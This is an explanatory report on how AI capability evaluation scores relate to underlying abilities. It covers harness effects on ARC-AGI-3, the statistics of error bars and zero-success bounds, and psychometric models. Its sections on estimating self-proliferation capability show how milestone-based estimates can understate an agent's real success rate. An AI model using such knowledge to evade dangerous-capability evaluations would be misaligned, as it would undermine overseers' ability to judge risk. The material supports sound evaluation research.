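# What AI capability evaluation scores can show about underlying abilities

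## Scores, abilities and the claims that connect them

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does, and summarizes the results as a score. Developers, regulators and journalists then use the score to support claims that go well beyond the test, such as that a model can reason, that it writes better software than its predecessor, or that it could not carry out a cyberattack alone. People infer these things rather than observe them directly, and the inference takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. Much of the theory behind such inferences comes from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, which psychologists developed for school examinations and intelligence tests.

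### One model, two scores

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI tests, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark (a fixed test given to many models). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

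ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and watches what changes. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, says the games should test exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. Both Astra scores come from a set of 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

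The percentage is not the share of games won. For each level the foundation compares the number of actions the model took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, which is roughly the median count among the people who finished that level. The score for the level is

$$S = \min(1.15,\ h/a)^2$$

An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more than early ones. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the human baseline in about 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest. ARC Prize reports that frontier models tend towards the second pattern.

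The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Astra's two results came from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory, prompts and limits on time or text. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays usable. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which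 control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline numbers are the best in their columns and come from different rows. Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the score doesn't rise steadily with effort, as Astra did worse on "low" than on "none". The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so a reader can't subtract a single "harness effect".

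### The terms, with a school exam as the example

A mathematics exam with twenty questions is a *test*, and each question is an *item*. In ARC-AGI-3, the items are the games and their levels. The *score* is the number that a marking rule assigns to the answers. The teacher cares less about those twenty questions than about the pupil's mathematical *ability*, meaning what the pupil can do across a range of problems and conditions, most of which never appear on any exam. This report uses *capability* to mean the same thing as ability.

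An ability in this sense, such as mathematical reasoning, is a *construct*, a theoretical quantity that people infer from observations and never observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which people can measure directly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion.

The harness corresponds to the rules of the exam room, which set whether pupils may use a calculator, how long they have and whether they may keep their scrap paper. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the pupil's best performance, such as by explaining the format clearly, giving practice papers or allowing a second sitting. For a model, it means better prompts, better tools, more attempts, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular kind of task.

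*Reliability* is how closely a score would repeat if the test-taker sat an equivalent test a week later under equivalent conditions. ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run, so its tables don't directly show this. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is tiny compared with the gap between the two harnesses, but it could explain the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%, so the table doesn't establish that Astra plays better on "high" than on "max".

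*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure, though theorists disagree about what validity is, as a later section discusses. If the exam consists of long word problems, the mark partly reflects how well the pupil reads, even if repeated testing gives the same result. There is a similar dispute about ARC-AGI-3. Its designers want reasoning to be the hard part, and they argue that seeing the grid is not what holds models back, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game once researchers gave it a purpose-built harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The designers' inference holds only if the harness helped with strategy and did not also help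 the model make sense of the grid. If perception governs the results, a low score may be weak evidence about planning.

### Which score is the ability?

ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill a human can, should be able to handle those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the features its maker built for it.

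OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's argument, since human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down.

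But a harness can also contain the answers. The foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, so its score reflects no ability. Partly to exclude this kind of help, *ARC-AGI-3* originally barred all harnesses from official results. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, has since made a finer distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost.

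Each score measures what Astra did under one set of conditions, not its ability itself. No score could measure the model alone, because a model needs surrounding software to press a key. The 99.9% is better evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this type, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the success has to come from the model. That success could still come from training on many similar puzzles, which the foundation believes happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, as long as those models took the test in the same harness.

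### Claims in order of strength

People have drawn very different conclusions from Astra's results. On OpenAI's launch page Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, credited the model with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", where the last three words matter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may one day look back and say AGI arrived at about this time and perhaps with this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Between the narrowest reading and the widest lie several kinds of claim, and each needs more support than the score alone provides. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

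1. *A did better than B on this test.* This needs equal conditions and a gap larger than the noise. Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, both in the Standard harness, qualifies easily. The comparison that spread in the press was 99.9% against 7.8%, which mixes harnesses; TNW admits to having printed it. The same two results, as 99.95% and 7.78%, stood in one column of ARC Prize's *Results* in November 2026, with no column for the harness.

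2. *A is better than B at the ability.* Now the test has to stand in for tasks it does not contain. At Astra's launch the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same mark, 61, on an index that combines several tests. Somebody who had seen only ARC-AGI-3 would have expected a gulf.

3. *A is better than B by this much.* Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's 7.8%, but it does not follow that Astra is eight times as able. The scoring rule squares efficiency. If both models had finished every level at an even pace, Sol would have needed only about 2.8 times as many actions.

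4. *A can do X.* A single honest success proves that a system did X once. "Can" usually promises more: that the system would do it again, and in places that look different from the test. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, grants that the model builds symbolic models of the games and calls the robustness of that capability the key question.

5. *A cannot do X.* Failure under one set of conditions does not establish this. In one of the public games no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level when OpenAI turned on its two settings, and Sol then solved all six. To claim inability, an evaluator has to argue that no reasonable amount of further elicitation would have changed the outcome.

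6. *A has, or has not, crossed a threshold.* This takes a claim about what a system can or cannot do and adds a line that somebody drew in advance, usually a level of dangerous capability. It inherits every weakness of the claim beneath it, and the position of the line needs a defence too.

The ordering is loose, since "A can do X" is easy to establish when X is one specific task and very hard when X is "reason". Salaudeen and colleagues say that a claim needs more evidence the further it lies from what the tester measured. For example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which use similar techniques, but poor evidence of human-expert mathematical reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems barely test.

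Claims about thresholds matter most in practice. AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to particular levels of capability. According to a Japanese news report, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, OpenAI treats Astra as having reached "Critical" cyber capability under its own framework and restricts requests that could lead to advanced attacks. The law has begun to work similarly. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Developers of those models take on heavier duties.

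Yet these duties apply to things that no test shows directly, and that evaluators often have good reason not to let happen. Nobody wants to test for autonomous replication (obtaining resources and setting up running copies of itself without human help) by letting a model succeed at it on the open internet. Evaluators instead test pieces of such a capability, or safe imitations of it, and reason from there. The gap between what they test and what they want to know can be wide. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed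 the several stages of the work. The first study tested only protocol writing, while the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent depends on the laboratory work.

### The chain of inference

A statement about a threshold is the last in a series of inferences that starts from runs, which are single attempts by a model at a task. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, describe how a careful designer makes a loose concept definite, turns it into a procedure, and applies the procedure to particular cases. Someone who interprets a score reasons in the opposite direction, from the cases back to the concept, and has to make an assumption at every step.

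| Link | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From runs to a success rate | The recorded runs are a fair sample of what the model would do if the evaluator repeated the test, and the marking is correct. |
| From a success rate to an ability estimate | The items represent a wider pool of tasks, and success across that pool depends on a common underlying ability. |
| From an ability estimate to a scale | The numbers can bear the arithmetic that people do with them, so that a gain of ten points means the same at the bottom as at the top. |
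| From a point on the scale to an interval | The stated range covers the uncertainty that matters, including the choice of tasks and harness as well as the luck of the runs. |
| From an interval to a named ability | The quantity behind the scores is the one the name stands for, and not something that merely tends to accompany it. |
| From a named ability to a threshold claim | The threshold marks a real change in danger, and the test drew out about as much as a determined user could. |

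Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing particular instances from drawing inferences about the populations behind them. The first link already requires such an inference, because moving from "Astra scored 62.7%", which describes a completed run, to "Astra scores 62.7%" means predicting the results of runs that ARC Prize has not made.

Better evidence for one claim connecting a score to an ability does not make up for weak evidence for another. ARC Prize could run Astra a hundred times in each harness and measure both average scores to within a fraction of a point, but that would not help settle whether the games measure planning or perception.

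## What a few runs show about a success rate

Repeated runs would give a precise estimate of Astra's average score on ARC Prize's 55 private games, but they would show much less about how it would score on 55 new games from the same designers. People use "success rate" for both scores.

### From a pass rate to a success probability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. For a given task, model and harness, there is some probability $\rho$ that an attempt succeeds. Nobody observes $\rho$. The evaluator runs the task $N$ times, counts $C$ successes and uses the pass rate $C/N$ as an estimate. If the attempts are independent, the pass rate scatters around $\rho$ with a typical error, the *standard error*, of

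$$\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/N}$$

When the true success rate $\rho$ is one half, the standard error of the measured rate is 16 percentage points for ten runs, 5 points for a hundred and 1.6 points for a thousand. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the probability $\rho$ also depends on the grader. A marking script that rejects correct answers lowers $\rho$, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

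### These tasks, or tasks like them

A test usually contains many tasks, each with its own $\rho$. An evaluator may want the model's true average on exactly these tasks, or its average over the wider population of tasks they represent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases his recommendations on the wider population, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

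Suppose an evaluator draws $M$ tasks at random from such a population and runs each one $N$ times. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the average pass rate, as an estimate of the population average, is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\text{average of } \rho(1-\rho)}{MN}$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the success probability varies from task to task. Extra runs increase $N$ and shrink the second term, which comes from chance variation between runs. They don't change $\tau^2/M$, because rerunning the same tasks gives no information about tasks the evaluator never drew. An evaluator who cares only about these particular tasks can ignore $\tau^2/M$.

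The table applies the formula to 20 tasks from a population in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these 20 tasks | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 6.5 points |

After the first few repeats, almost all the remaining uncertainty about the population comes from having only 20 tasks. An evaluator can accidentally hide this uncertainty by counting repeated runs as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks and got an average of 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 points for the population. Counting the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, almost three times too small.

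Switching off the randomness doesn't help either. An evaluator can set a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word and repeated runs agree. Miller considers true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single ordinary run has the same variance per question, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't make the score a more precise estimate for the population of questions.

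All of this assumes that the tasks are drawn at random, but benchmark designers usually choose them deliberately. If three quarters of the tasks in a population are hard for a model (20% success) and one quarter are easy (80%), the model's true average success rate is 35%. A benchmark with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks would converge on 50%, no matter how many tasks and runs it had.

When two models take the same tasks, the difference between their scores is often measured much more precisely than either score. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Milletarì and Kundu used 104 tasks about handling bookings to compare a Qwen model before and after extra training. It scored 53.4% before and 62.7% after, each with a standard error of more than 3 points. The gap of 9.3 points had a standard error of only 1.1. Treating the two scores as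 unrelated would have given 4.8. An evaluator can therefore be sure that one model beats another on a kind of task while still being quite unsure how good either is.

### Why related tasks count as fewer

Tests often contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

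Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If the tasks come in groups of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With $r = 0$ the grouping is harmless. With $r = 1$ a whole group is worth one task.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small mathematics model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula ten variants of one template carry about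 as much information as 1.3 unrelated problems. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval, which ignores templates, was about as wide as with 100 and contained the score for the full pool in only 51% of draws.

The correlation varies a lot between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming tasks from 12 Python code repositories, and tasks from the same repository were only slightly correlated (about 0.04). Even so, forty tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, while forty tasks from eight repositories gave as much as forty random ones.

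An evaluator with very few sources can't estimate from the test alone how much uncertainty comes from correlation between tasks from the same source, because two repositories give almost no information about how much repositories differ. When Qiu tried this, his 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Using the correlation from earlier models' results on the same benchmark raised that to about 95%. This method needs earlier results, which a new test of a dangerous capability may not have.

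### The dispute over error bars

Miller's basic method is to report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many important tests now have tens of questions rather than thousands. They simulated 80,000 small test results from models whose true success rates they knew, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, less often. Intervals that used Miller's correction for related questions also contained it too rarely on small tests. They recommend other intervals, which a later section explains.

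The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard method for tests with thousands of independent questions. The shortfall in coverage at 100 questions is also much smaller than the one Qiu found, where ignoring the templates cut coverage from 95% to about half. For a test of moderate size, the evaluator should worry more about where the tasks came from than about which formula to use. The one method that worked for small groups of related questions assumed the same statistical model that had generated the simulated data, an advantage that an evaluator with real data can't count on.

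The standard method does not work, however, when the observed success rate is 0 or 1. If a model fails every run, the estimated success rate is 0, the formula gives a standard error of 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten failures proved that success is impossible. Tests of dangerous capabilities can easily produce nothing but failures, so this case needs a different calculation.

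### When every run fails

Suppose a model has failed all $n$ independent runs of a task. If its true success probability is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out any $p$ that makes the record too surprising, by convention any that would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

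| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. They don't suggest that it does, since a model that can never succeed would also fail all ten.

If a model fails ten tasks a hundred times each, its average success rate on those ten tasks is below about 0.3%. The thousand failures are much weaker evidence about the wider population of similar tasks, because they cover only ten of them. Even if the model could reliably solve 26% of that population, ten tasks drawn at random would include none of the ones it can solve about one time in twenty.

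Repeated attempts can also make success likely when the success rate is low. A model that succeeds 1% of the time, a rate that 299 failures only just rule out, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often try again, so the success rate for one attempt may not be what matters for safety. But doing enough runs to push the upper bound much lower is rarely practical when each run takes hours.

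### Multiplying the stages

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper way to estimate very low success rates for agents, which are models in a harness that lets them act over many steps. Their *milestone method* has four steps:

1. Split the task into stages, each ending in a milestone that the agent has to reach before the next.
2. For each stage, prepare the situation the agent would be in if it had already passed the earlier milestones.
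3. Run the agent several times from each prepared situation and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply the success rates of the stages.

In symbols, for a task with $k$ milestones,

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

where $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of reaching the second milestone from a state in which the agent has reached the first.

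If an agent passes each stage of a two-stage task one time in twenty, it completes the whole task on average once in 400 runs. If the evaluator makes 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and about 95 of the runs will end in the first stage and give no information about the second. If the evaluator instead runs each stage separately 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, and the estimate of the success rate for the whole task has roughly a tenth of the variance.

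DeepMind's researchers used the method on tasks related to self-proliferation, their term for something close to autonomous replication. On one task, "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial at below one in 2,700.

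The calculation is Bayesian. It starts from the belief that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at each stage, independently of the other stages, and updates that belief with the results. Ten failures lower the expected rate at a stage from one half to one twelfth. Combining the four stages gives an expected rate for the whole task of about one in 20,700, and a 97.5% probability that the true rate lies below the published bound. An evaluator who tested only the whole task would need almost 10,000 runs, all of them failures, to establish the same bound at 97.5% confidence. DeepMind's researchers had 40 runs per model, each covering one stage.

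The assumptions have to supply the rest, mainly through the multiplication of success rates across stages. The same forty failures can also be analyzed without starting beliefs, by ruling out success rates that would make the record too surprising. At 97.5% confidence, this gives an upper bound of about one in 16,600 for a single trial. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they differ sixfold on identical data, so neither should be taken very literally. The number of stages matters far more. With ten failures per stage, the second method gives a bound of about one in three for an undivided task, one in 35 for two stages, and one in 59 billion for eight. A tiny number is right if the agent really must pass eight separate stages that it nearly always fails, but if the stages aren't separate, the number reflects how finely somebody divided the task.

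A single cause can affect every stage of a task. For example, an agent might usually fail every stage because it misuses one tool, but occasionally use the tool correctly and then pass every stage. Its chance of finishing the task would equal the share of occasions on which it uses the tool correctly, not the product of its chances of passing each stage. If it failed on all of forty separate occasions, that share could still be as high as about 9%.

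The method also assumes that the milestones are the only route to the goal and that the prepared situations are no harder for the agent than the ones it would reach by itself. An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by using only the first stage, which starts where the task itself starts. If the task can't be finished without passing the first milestone, the ten published failures at that stage limit the success rate for the whole task to at most 31%, with 97.5% confidence.

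### Testing the shortcuts on known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone method on tasks that an agent completes often enough to measure its success rate directly. Their ten tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders, had two to eight milestones each. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for each task they made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. They started most later stages from the agent's own successful work on the earlier ones.

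The method did well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the planned order. The measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% range for just one task. But when any run with the right final answer counted as a success, which is what matters in practice, seven of the ten measured rates were above the range.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its range | Measured rate, final answer only |
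|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 33% | 29% |

The count of seven slightly overstates the case, because 100 runs don't measure the rates exactly. The miss on the Collatz task is less than a point and could easily be chance. The misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too big to be chance. They happened because the agent found ways to the answer that skipped the planned milestones. In one task, the researchers expected it to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour.

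The agent-script task most resembles the situation in which evaluators would want to use the method. Its measured rate was ten times the upper end of the range. The task also shows how much the estimate can depend on the prepared situation. The agent passed the first stage in only seven of 100 runs, and its work in those seven was poor. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Neither estimate matched the measured rate, which was 1% under the strict marking.

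Højmark and colleagues also tested DeepMind's fallback for stages that an agent never passes, *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model proposes $N$ possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model needed. If the expert picks the action at position $i$, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

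$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

A first-place pick therefore costs a factor of 2, a second-place pick a factor of 6, and a third-place pick a factor of 12.

Even a perfect step halves the estimate. One of the ten tasks asked the agent only to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it, and the agent succeeded in 96% of its runs. Expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is what eight first-place picks produce. For the freon task it gave 0.2%, against a measured 91%. Across the ten tasks the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the measured rates, so they can't be used even to rank the tasks by difficulty. The estimates are not usable as success probabilities, though watching how far an agent gets with help may still uncover behaviour that it would rarely show alone.

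When these methods missed badly, they tended to underestimate the agent's ability, which is dangerous for a safety claim. We don't know how large their error would be at a rate of one in 2,700, because the experiment measured rates only from 1% to 96%. Checking a rate that low would take thousands of complete runs, which the methods are meant to avoid.

### How many attempts, and what a failure costs

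The published bound for "Implement paper", even if right, covers only one complete trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what the same forty failures imply about a series of many attempts. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt and require 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task.

The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it reaches, it needs only four successes in total, and the claim holds for no more than ten attempts.

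In practice, agents often keep their progress. An agent that has opened an account on a server, for example, doesn't normally lose it because the next command fails. If the success rate at each milestone were about 9%, the highest the record allows, an agent that keeps its progress would finish the task within forty attempts 47% of the time. So the forty failures that gave a bound of one in 2,700 for one trial can't rule out a success rate of almost one half for an agent that keeps its progress and has forty attempts.

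Even the limit of ten attempts depends on two conditions that the forty runs did not test. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance at each milestone must never exceed its chance from the prepared starting points, whatever happened in earlier attempts. An agent that learns from its failures would break the second condition.

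## Estimating an ability from test items, and where a test stops discriminating

Suppose one model passes 80% of an easy test and another passes 60% of a hard one. Even if both rates are exact, we can't tell which model is more able without an assumption about how ability and difficulty combine to produce right and wrong answers. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) call this assumption a theory of capability. They argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability already relies on one, usually without stating it.

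*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) makes a similar point with a mercury thermometer. People trust the height of the column as a measure of temperature because they know how mercury expands with heat. For tests, there are several competing accounts of how an ability produces answers.

### Three theories applied to the same answers

Imagine a test of twelve questions. Four involve only algebra, four involve only programming, and four involve both.

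| | Algebra (4) | Programming (4) | Both (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

*Classical test theory* splits the observed score $\phi$ into a true score and an error:

$$\phi = \theta + \varepsilon$$

The true score $\theta$ is the average the model would get over many equivalent versions of the test. The errors, which are the differences between observed scores and the true score, must average zero and not depend on $\theta$. Every question counts the same, so two models that each answer 67% of the questions correctly get the same score, even if they got different questions right. Jo and Wilson say nearly all AI evaluations work this way. The true score depends on the test as well as the model, so it falls if the evaluator swaps in harder questions.

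*Item response theory* (IRT) separates the model's ability from the properties of each item. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

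In the *one-parameter* or Rasch version, all items discriminate equally, so two models with the same total on the same items get the same ability estimate. With every difficulty set to zero, A and B both get 0.69. But if the four mixed questions discriminate twice as sharply as the others, each counts double. A then has 12 points out of 16 and B has 10, and their estimates become 0.76 and 0.34. When both models answer the same items, passing a hard item earns no extra credit for its difficulty, but difficulty does matter when they answer different items.

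*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single ability with a list of skills, each of which the model has ($S_k = 1$) or lacks ($S_k = 0$). The evaluator decides which skills each question involves and how they combine. Under an AND rule the model needs all of them, as with 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. Under an OR rule any one is enough, as when a model could solve an equation by hand or write a program to search for the answer. With the products running over the skills a question involves,

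$$\eta_{\text{AND}} = \prod_k S_k, \qquad \eta_{\text{OR}} = 1-\prod_k (1-S_k)$$

A model with $\eta = 1$ answers correctly unless it slips, and a model with $\eta = 0$ answers wrongly unless it guesses well.

Suppose slips and lucky guesses each happen 20% of the time, and every combination of skills is equally likely before we see the answers. Under the OR rule, Model A almost certainly (99.6%) has algebra and lacks programming. Under the AND rule, it either lacks programming and guessed all four mixed questions correctly, or has both skills and slipped on all four programming questions, and these explanations are equally likely. Model B probably has both skills (89%) under either rule.

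The twelve answers therefore support a tie, a lead for A, or two different skill profiles, depending on the theory. Truong and Koyejo point out that data often can't show which theory is right.

Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the answers of seven small open models. Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models the same way, although IRT separated some models that accuracy couldn't. The estimates of particular skills were less stable. When Jo and Wilson used a network of connected skills that included "world knowledge", the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same, because failures on film recommendations and questions about causes could then be attributed to missing knowledge.

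### Errors that do not average out

All of these theories treat whatever ability doesn't explain as luck, which should cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson tested this by asking each question 20 times in its original form and in 20 rewordings, and by shuffling the order of multiple-choice answers. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with between one and seven billion parameters, and eight tasks with between 146 and 500 questions each. The tasks included choosing the longer of two words, spotting the sarcastic sentence, and judging whether an argument is valid.

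Rewording the questions shifted a model's average on a task by up to 15 percentage points. With 20 answers to each of at least 146 questions, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the rewordings, while two others scored higher. On the questions about causes, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the 7-billion one in the original wording but lower after rewording.

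Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single question varied between wordings by 10 to 50 points on average, depending on the model and task. This figure is less convincing because they seem to have collected one answer per wording. If so, a model with a 50% chance of answering each wording correctly would show a variation of 50 points from luck alone.

They tried a smaller version with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The shifts were at most about 8 points on the film questions and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This suggests the problem isn't confined to tiny models, though it doesn't show how sensitive the newest ones are.

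To represent such effects, Jo and Wilson add terms to the classical formula for item $i$:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i$$

The new terms stand for shifts due to the wording $x_i$, the settings $h$ (such as temperature), and the context $c$, which includes the system prompt. Only $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. If a test has one wording per question and the same people wrote them all, their habits affect the whole test. A style that lowers a model's score by 5 points on a typical question will lower its average by about 5 points, whether the test has a hundred questions or a hundred thousand. The test then resembles a single group of related tasks, and as with Qiu's code repositories, evaluators can't use one group to estimate how much groups differ. The settings and the context vary even less, since evaluators usually fix them for the entire test.

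Using several rewordings of each question helps if together they better represent the ways people would naturally ask it. Nobody knows the full range of natural wordings, so the evaluator still has to assume that the shifts caused by wording average to zero across that range. This assumption also changes the meaning of "ability" from success on the question as written to average success across natural ways of asking it.

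Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use a benchmark as a quick engineering tool, which needn't measure anything precisely as long as the score rises when the product improves. They object when people take the same score as evidence about progress or safety. They want evaluators to report what a higher score means, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory.

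### How much one answer tells

Even if all the remaining error is luck, some questions tell us far more about ability than others. The one-parameter version of IRT shows how much more. Its unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

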